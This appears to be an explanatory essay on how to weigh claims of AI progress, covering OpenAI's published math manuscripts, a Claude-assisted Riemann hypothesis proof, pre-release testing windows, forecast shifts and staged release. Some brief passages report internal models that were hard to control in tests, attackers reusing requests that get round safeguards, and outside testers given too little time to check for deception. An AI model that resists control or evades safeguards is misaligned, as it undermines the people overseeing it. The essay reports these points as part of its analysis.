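On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* identifies it only as an internal frontier model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, many on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

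As with the Riemann hypothesis proof made with Claude, outsiders can check these proofs without the model because every step is written out. Lean makes checking faster and more reliable by having a computer confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. But Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly easier statement. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) cautions, about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, that someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the proof contains no gaps or unusual assumptions.

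About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers had to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three preprints within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that ruined its main argument, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had discovered the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error.

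Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but nobody had time to read most of them in a day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field, considered seven of them relevant and found that only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some were also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, quotes a senior colleague who said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one straight into the bin. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

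If most of the proofs hold up, the release is strong evidence that the model can do research mathematics. Luck on one question can't explain hundreds of correct proofs of open problems. But a correct proof doesn't show how often the model fails, what its successes cost or how much help it had.

OpenAI disclosed more about failures than companies usually do. It said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9%. The rate is imprecise partly because one family can include several results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also says that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved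 other problems.

The choice of problems also matters. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model itself had come up with them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did propose many of its own problems, its success rate might be quite different on problems that mathematicians choose. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help settle this.

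The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. That figure may not include failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. Willison (2026) raised the same issue about ten results that OpenAI published in August from an internal version of Astra. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but didn't say how many other problems had cost as much without producing a result.

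Human help is the hardest of these to check from outside. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. International Business Times reports that the company didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained useful hints. Some results were exceptions, including one on the Riemann zeta function whose text a person had edited for readability.

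Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI met part of this request, publishing estimates of the computing power, the number of problems attempted and, for ten families, summaries of the model's reasoning.

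A smaller trial in February gives a clearer success rate. First Proof was a set of ten research problems whose authors had solved them but not published the answers. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had run an internal model on all ten. At least five attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, and experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. Outsiders chose the problems and their number was known, so the result is easier to interpret than a much larger collection of successes. However, OpenAI's researchers helped the model by sometimes asking it to refine or clarify an argument, and they used ChatGPT to help check and format the proofs.

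A correct answer may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature, not at proving new theorems.

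### How long do outside testers get?

For abilities that leave no checkable proof, such as helping with a biological weapon or deceiving a user, the public depends much more on people who can test the model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects public figures on how long these testers had access. miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. It covers only cases where someone disclosed a length of time, so it may not be typical of the industry.

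| Model and release date | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
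| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a research nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, the UK institute is a government body, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release, close to that minimum. Most of the other testers had well under half that time.

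A short test can find an obvious danger, but it is much weaker evidence that a danger is absent. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. The model came out on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

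Several testers also worked on a version that customers never used. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. This is partly unavoidable, because testers who start earlier have more time, but the developer will probably change the model more before release. A sensible compromise would be to give testers several weeks with an early checkpoint and then enough time to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

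Public statements about early access often leave out these details. In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had given the US government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing. Rozen's brief report, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*, doesn't mention how long the government had, which checkpoint it tested or what it found.

### Questions to ask about a claim

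A reader who hears that an unreleased model has done something remarkable can ask:

- Who chose the tasks, and could the developer have trained the model on them? New problems from outsiders are the best evidence.
- How many problems and attempts were there in total? Without these numbers, a success shows that something is possible but not that it is likely.
- How much computing power did the work take, including the failed attempts, and can customers buy the same setting?
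- What software and tools did the model have? If the company compares it with another model, did both have the same ones?
- Who marked the answers, and who paid them? If the output is a proof or a program, has anyone outside the company checked it?
- What did people contribute? They may have written hints into the prompt, asked for corrections, edited the text or picked the best answer.
- Is this the checkpoint that the company will release? If not, has anyone repeated the important tests on the one it will?

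## How do demonstrations change beliefs about AI progress?

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude, on his personal website. The case shows unusually clearly how people change their minds about AI, because outsiders could check the result within a day and forecasters had already published dates and odds. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

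### A proof that outsiders checked in a day

The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians know how far the usual estimate of the number of primes can be from the actual number.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof that a person could read. According to Hindustan Times, he had generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages and decided it was unreadable. He also admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

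Hindustan Times thought that checking the code could take weeks. The communities around Lean and Mathlib said the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), explains what they checked:

- The wording of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
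- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib, so Alpöge hadn't proved an easier statement by mistake.
- Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks, which shows that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A few extra checks were still running on 22 November, according to the Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but the finished ones had found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved that day. Its rules require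 publication and a wait of at least two years, so the listing is weak evidence about whether the proof is right.

These checks establish the theorem, but not how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting and that it then supplied crucial steps and "far outpaced" him. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Their individual contributions and the amount of computing power used were unclear at first, according to Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which relays The Washington Post. The proof is therefore much better evidence of what Claude can do with an expert who has thought about the problem since his student days than of what it would do for anyone who asked.

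### What forecasters expected

Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In July they had expected one in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof made with AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium problems by the end of the year. When someone asked Claude how likely it was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

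The superforecasters' 10% forecast could have been sensible, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Claude's forecast of 0.05% was much worse, since an event with that chance should happen about once in 2,000 times. The Metaculus date is harder to judge because it is roughly the date by which forecasters thought a proof was as likely as not, which leaves some chance of a proof in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that many people on the site don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

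Forecasters also had some warning. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a result about the zeta function, though it did not resolve the Riemann hypothesis. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October it announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians saw as a stepping stone to the full hypothesis. The Metaculus forecast moved from the 2040s to 2035, which suggests that people responded to news like this, but far too little.

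Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, knew about the October result, which he had never expected to see in his lifetime. He still called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

When Claude later reviewed its forecast, it decided its biggest mistake was not asking why anyone had posed the question. People are more likely to ask about a 40-day window when they have heard something, so the question was itself evidence that a proof might already exist.

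### From 5% to over 50% in a week

The Riemann question had an answer by 21 November, so the more interesting forecasts after that are about problems still open. The most famous of these is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, for example, but filling one in can take a long time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

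In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price roughly indicates its probability. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and technology, who noted that prices in real-money markets implied a more than 50% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028. A week earlier, the implied chance was 5%.

A chance of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 50% means even odds. To justify moving from 5% to 50%, the week's news would have to be about 19 times as likely if someone resolves P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody does. The Riemann proof alone is probably not such strong evidence, since it belongs to a different branch of mathematics.

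But traders had other evidence too. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had considered a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. OpenAI released nine more papers the next day, including one on the fastest possible way to multiply large matrices, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

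A trader could also consider that AI took about six weeks to go from the stepping stone to the full problem in the Riemann case, according to the timeline in Alpöge's note. This is only one example, and P versus NP may be much further from its own stepping stone, but it makes assuming a delay of decades seem less safe.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind far less on a related question. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he says he had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another conjecture about how difficult problems are to solve, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%. He was judging which answer is true, while traders were betting on when anyone would prove it either way, so his small change doesn't conflict with the market. He wrote only that nobody knew when a proof would come.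 A day later, he said he felt for the first time that one was "not far".

Mowshowitz thinks that 5% had been too low but that the market overreacted, and he objects to a price that implied a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days. He seems right on both points. The week's results justified a large increase because they removed a major reason to think the problem was beyond current AI. But to justify a 16% chance by New Year, traders had to believe that a lab nearly had a proof, and no published result showed that.

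A prediction market's price can reflect real private knowledge or just rumours that traders mistake for it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Semafor's *The digital casinos need pit bosses* describes Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets, as having "a massive insider-trading problem or the appearance of one". McKenzie said he had stayed out of the P versus NP market partly because he didn't think his "whisper network" was better than other buyers'.

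All these figures compare beliefs before and after a busy week, so they can't isolate the effect of any one demonstration. Researchers could measure that effect by showing a result to a random half of a group, asking everyone for forecasts, and later checking which half forecast more accurately. They could also test whether a polished demonstration persuades people more than a table that includes the model's failures.

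### How much is a claim worth before anyone checks it?

Suppose a company might have made a breakthrough on any of 1,000 problems, and has made one on 100 of them, or 10%. Suppose also that someone claims a breakthrough in 90% of the real cases and, through error, exaggeration or gossip, in 30% of the others. That makes 90 true claims and 270 false ones. A quarter of the claims are true, so a claim should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of a breakthrough on that problem from 10% to 25%.

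Now suppose the reader ignores claims and waits for an outside check that passes 90% of real breakthroughs and only 2% of other results. Then 90 real results and 18 false ones pass, so a result that passes has an 83% chance of being real. The check identifies the same share of real breakthroughs as the claims do, but it is much more informative because it passes so few false ones.

A reader who hears the claim and then learns that the result passed the check would reach about 94% confidence, but only if the claim and the check go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the company wrote both, the check adds much less.

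The numbers are made up, but false claims about the Riemann hypothesis are common enough to make the first case realistic. Mint's *Riemann* recounts that in 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, said he had a "simple proof". The problem stayed open for another eight years. Logan (2025) told Lean users in April that he had formalised a proof in 17 modules that compiled in full, and invited them to try to break it. That didn't settle the hypothesis either. So a mathematician's reputation or a claim of verification in Lean isn't enough to show that a proof is correct.

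There was good reason to believe Alpöge's claim even on the first day. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98% or 99% confident in it before the Lean community had finished checking the proof. Alpöge had already helped to produce other results with AI, and he had released the complete code, so anyone with enough computing power could test it and find an error. Someone with a weak proof would have had little reason to make testing so easy. Maynard's remaining doubt was mostly about whether the code proved the right statement.

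After the proof passed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that this result differed from earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. In his view, nobody could say that AI had simply solved a famous problem that happened to be easy for it. He expects the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself.

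The first half of this argument is strong, because a company can't choose its best example afterwards if everyone agreed on one beforehand. The second half is less certain. *Understanding AI* suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could prove great theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can check a model's proofs as many times as needed, but most work has no equivalent check, and even AI research often requires slow and expensive experiments. The proof should therefore change beliefs about mathematics a great deal, beliefs about other easily checked work somewhat less, and beliefs about tasks like wedding planning hardly at all.

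Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician, released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages on the same day, after about 12 years of work without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't ready for submission. If the proof holds up, the hypothesis was closer to human reach than forecasters believed, which makes Claude's success slightly less surprising. Alpöge and Claude were still much faster, taking about six weeks.

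### The day after the share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* called it the largest initial public offering in history. Alpöge announced the proof the next day. The share price was falling towards the offer price that Friday morning, so the obvious suspicion was that the company had timed the news to support the shares.

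Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes Alpöge himself as writing that "the precise timing is horrible". The proof had come together late on Sunday 15 November, and he messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. He said that "there was a constraint to respect" and that he was responsible for not waiting even longer. He added that there was "an obvious cynical view" but that "it is false".

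He didn't explain the constraint, though limits on publicity around a share sale are an obvious candidate. His answer is plausible, because a company that wanted a higher price for its new shares would have announced the proof before the sale. But people who already owned shares could still gain from good news on the second day, so the order of events doesn't rule out a financial benefit.

The motive makes no difference to the proof, because the checkers accept or reject the code regardless of who profits. Motive matters much more in cases such as a demonstration to investors, who have to trust the company about how it chose the examples. A private result can also matter before the public hears of it. Because of the delay, investors who bought on 19 November could not have known that an Anthropic employee believed he had solved the most famous problem in mathematics.

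### Rumours of broken codes

After the Riemann proof, many people wondered what else the companies had. Some suspected that an AI had learned to break the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. That encryption relies on certain mathematical problems being very hard to solve.

Coin-Turk's *Bitcoin söylentisi günler içinde büyüdü, kanıt ortaya konmadı* summarises what Alex Thorn, head of research at the investment firm Galaxy Digital, found when he tried to trace the rumour. The earliest post, from 15 November, suggested that cryptocurrency prices were falling because an AI lab had broken Bitcoin's signature system. On 20 November, a researcher asked whether someone had found an attack on a different kind of cryptography. A day later, an anonymous account cited a friend who had supposedly heard inside a lab that a fast way to factor large numbers was near. By 24 November,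 another account had heard that a lab had privately proved P = NP. None of these people claimed to have seen a proof.

The four posts together may have been little better evidence than the first alone, though someone who read them all might have felt that the evidence was piling up. Four independent accounts of the same breakthrough would have been strong evidence, but each post described a different one, and the later authors may well have read or heard the earlier rumours.

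Aaronson's involvement made the rumour harder to dismiss. He first wrote that he had heard rumours and expected big news in cryptography, but warned that the story might have changed in the retelling. He later struck out this comment and asked readers not to use it as evidence of a fast factoring method. Yet *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that labs were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Coin-Turk reports that the specific result he had heard about was theoretical and, he believed, no urgent threat to existing systems. His account deserves more weight than an anonymous one because he is an expert writing under his own name, but he was also repeating what others had told him, didn't name his sources, and made a much narrower claim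 than the one that spread.

The published results gave little reason to fear that AI would break encryption. The Riemann proof provides no way to attack it, as analysts at the brokerage K33 said in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026). A higher chance that someone will soon settle P versus NP doesn't make encryption much less safe either, because most experts expect that P ≠ NP, and proving that would break no codes. Even a proof that P = NP might not give anyone a method fast enough to break codes in practice. AI could still find a way to break a particular code, whatever the answer to P versus NP.

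Zakura, a team that works on the cryptocurrency Zcash, urged users to move their money out of an older part of the system, citing the Riemann claim and unsubstantiated rumours. It also called practical attacks "highly speculative". A simple precaution can make sense against an unlikely disaster, so the two statements aren't necessarily inconsistent. But outsiders could easily take such a warning as confirmation, even though Zakura had no more proof than anyone else.

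### Q*, a closed-door briefing and Mythos Preview

In 2023, reports that OpenAI's Q* project had produced a model that could do grade-school mathematics similarly led some people to wonder whether the company had built something that threatened humanity. If Reuters was right that Q* led to o1, the project did matter, but the early evidence didn't support the most dramatic interpretations.

In January 2025, expectations rose again after reports that Altman would brief US officials behind closed doors. He asked people on social media to cut their expectations and denied that OpenAI had built AGI. Altman usually has an interest in making OpenAI's technology sound impressive, so a denial from him is more believable than a boast, but outsiders couldn't check either the denial or the rumours. A closed briefing encourages speculation because the public learns that something is important enough to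 show officials without learning what it is.

Anthropic gave the public more information in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking to release. Withholding it was alarming in itself, because companies rarely turn down customers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, replied that the model was close to the existing trend.

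Marcus could be right and the alarm could still be justified. If models get steadily better at attacking software, one of them will eventually be able to do serious damage, even if it is only slightly better than the one before. People who worry about security care about that threshold, while forecasters care about the rate of improvement. A model close to the trend therefore gives forecasters little reason to bring their dates forward, but it may give a hospital an excellent reason to update its old computers.

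### Why staff and the public see different things

More than two dozen sources told Mills about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the companies' unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and that recent breakthroughs have shocked researchers. Part of the difference between insiders and the public is that insiders learn about advances earlier. Alpöge knew about the proof for almost five days before the public did, and some OpenAI staff knew about the work behind o1 for many months.

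Staff also see a model's failures. The public saw one Riemann proof, without a list of the other problems the model had tried. An employee who uses a model every day can learn which tasks it usually gets wrong, and may be both more impressed and more worried than someone who has only read an announcement. Mills's sources described models that were hard to control in internal tests, and a company is unlikely to include such behavior in a demonstration.

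However, working at an AI company doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of AI progress. Many employees see other teams' work only when those teams present it, so selective demonstrations can mislead them as well as the public. They may also own shares or spend most of their time with people who expect rapid progress. The people who tell a reporter about their fears aren't a random sample of staff, so Mills's article can't show how common their view is.

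Outsiders have good reason to discount what employees say, because a worried researcher and an eager salesperson might describe a new model in equally dramatic terms. But some outsiders are too skeptical, and people who have ignored repeated exaggerated claims can easily ignore a true one. Aaronson expected many people to deny that AI had proved VP ≠ VNP, even though both companies published Lean code, and to seize on trivial oddities in the files.

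Outsiders can form a better view when they can use the models themselves. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They said that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier, had generated all the main ideas with minimal help, and that they had then checked and simplified the work. Academics had chosen the problem, and other researchers could try the same model on their own problems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own announcements that week could not offer this kind of evidence.

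## Is it safer to release in small steps or to hold a model back?

OpenAI argues for releasing models in small steps because it expects AI to improve gradually. If progress is gradual, each model is much like the next, so the problems people have with today's model help developers anticipate problems with tomorrow's. In its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden leap, which would leave developers little to do beforehand except practise. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and has concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

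The case for holding a model back applies even if capabilities improve gradually. One model in the series could still do damage nobody can repair, and its developer might find out too late.

### What developers learn from use

OpenAI had set out much of its argument in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said a gradual transition would let people experience AI's benefits and problems for themselves and give governments time to regulate while the stakes were still fairly low. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without experience. It wanted to avoid situations in which the world has only "one shot to get it right".

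Some faults are also too rare for tests to find. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A million conversations would almost certainly include the fault, but someone would still have to notice it.

The best evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model. It had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on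 how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

OpenAI had studied misuse for years but still guessed wrong about some of its main forms. However, GPT-3 ran on the company's own servers, so staff could monitor users and cut them off. The company also started with a private trial, set quotas and kept a waiting list for more than a year. GPT-3's release is therefore good evidence for letting a limited group use a model under supervision, but much weaker evidence for opening a model to everyone at once.

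### What a later fix can't repair

Learning from mistakes works well if the mistakes are small. If a chatbot gives bad advice about vitamins, its developer can correct it, perhaps within hours. But if a model gives someone a workable method for making a biological weapon, that person still has the method after the developer closes their account.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, made a similar objection to OpenAI's 2025 statement. He called gradual rollouts "reckless experimenting on the public" and said they may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

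Attackers also learn from using a released model. Someone who wants to get around its safeguards can try thousands of requests, share the ones that work, and reuse them on the next model. The developer learns from these attempts too, so the public gets safer only if the developer fixes weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate and align, and that this can mean giving up immediate profit. Waiting helps only if the developer uses the time for this work.

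The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because how long a company delays its releases is separate from how large the steps between them are. If a company holds every model for six months, the public still gets the same small steps, only later, whereas if it skips four models and releases the fifth, the public gets one large step. OpenAI's argument about adapting gradually is a good reason not to skip models, but hardly an objection to a fixed delay.

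OpenAI has kept the option of holding models back. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Its 2025 statement lists some alternatives to general release, such as restricting a model to trusted users or releasing tools the model developed instead of the model itself.

Critics doubted that the company would act on this. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* imagines ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison shows a real weakness in OpenAI's promise, since the company would decide for itself when the danger had become real and would earn money from its models until then. But by late 2026, OpenAI had acted on its promise by restricting access to GPT-5.4-Cyber and postponing GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds.

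### Sutskever's "straight shot"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, went much further toward holding models back. In June 2024, a month after leaving the company, he announced Safe Superintelligence, which would try to build AI systems smarter than humans without selling anything before then. In its launch statement, quoted by the news site OODA Loop, the new company promised "one goal and one product". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, the founders wanted to insulate their safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

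By November 2025, Sutskever was less sure about going straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where the "rat race" forces companies to make difficult trade-offs, but he had come to put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance".

Sutskever's main reason for reconsidering was that most people, including most who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine powerful AI, and that reading an essay about what AI will do is very different from watching an AI do it. He predicted that once AI is visibly powerful, governments and the public will want to act, and AI companies will become much more paranoid about safety. His practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time to build.

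In another argument for gradual release, Patel said he couldn't think of a technology that people had made safer mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and fixed them. This argument is strong for ordinary faults such as an aeroplane crash, after which investigators can improve every other aeroplane. It gets weaker as the worst possible failure gets larger.

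Sutskever replied that he would release even a superintelligence gradually, so the main question was what to release first. He also expected such a system to learn by trial and error after deployment, like a bright teenager starting a job. If so, much of its learning would have happened after release even under his original plan.

His change of mind is notable because he had built a company around the opposite idea, though he said only that it "may" affect the company's plans. His argument is mostly about the need to show people powerful AI, and a demonstration could do some of that without a general release.

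### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report that accompanied the last version, describes what OpenAI and its partners did during the delay.

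| Parameters | Released in 2019 | What OpenAI published with it | Average credibility of its news stories (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | A paper and blog post about GPT-2 | Not in the study |
| 355 million | May | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | The first version of the report | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | An updated report and a better detector | 6.91 |

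The credibility scores come from a study by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. OpenAI had each of the three larger models write 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The 774-million version scored significantly higher than the 355-million one, but the difference between the two largest could be due to chance. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

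This was useful to know before the last step. Anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version, and the largest model was on average only slightly more convincing. A propagandist would care more about a model's best stories than its average, but the gap there was small too. In the same study, 19 of the 200 readers gave the largest model perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next largest.

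OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise the model's writing. Its simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, on a test where guessing would score 50%. A better detector reached about 95% for the largest model.

A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. If a machine wrote 100 of a website's 10,000 posts, and the detector was equally accurate on both kinds, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six accusations would be false. The report recommended that websites also look at other signs of abuse, such as how quickly an account produces text.

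Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of four outside partners with early access, trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing. The retrained models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary. GROVER, a detector from another research group, missed most of their output but almost never flagged human writing, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, investigators would have good reason to suspect a machine.

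The partners had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and the company could block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral body choose who gets early access, so that testers don't have to fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

OpenAI couldn't control how long a model like GPT-2 stayed out of public hands, because other people could replicate it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, did so but decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released their version of the largest model in August, so OpenAI's nine-month delay kept a model of this kind from the public for only about six months. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, argued that delaying a model for security only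 works if the model is difficult to replicate.

Holding a model back gains less time as computing gets cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes software that lets anyone with eight suitable chips train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in an hour and a half.

Throughout 2019, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It saw people discussing misuse, which it attributed to press coverage of the launch, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. The few people who announced plans seemed to lack the skill to carry them out. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see what criminal groups or states were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. It decided to release the largest version partly because it had found little misuse, and partly because people were using the smaller versions for tasks such as correcting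 grammar and completing code.

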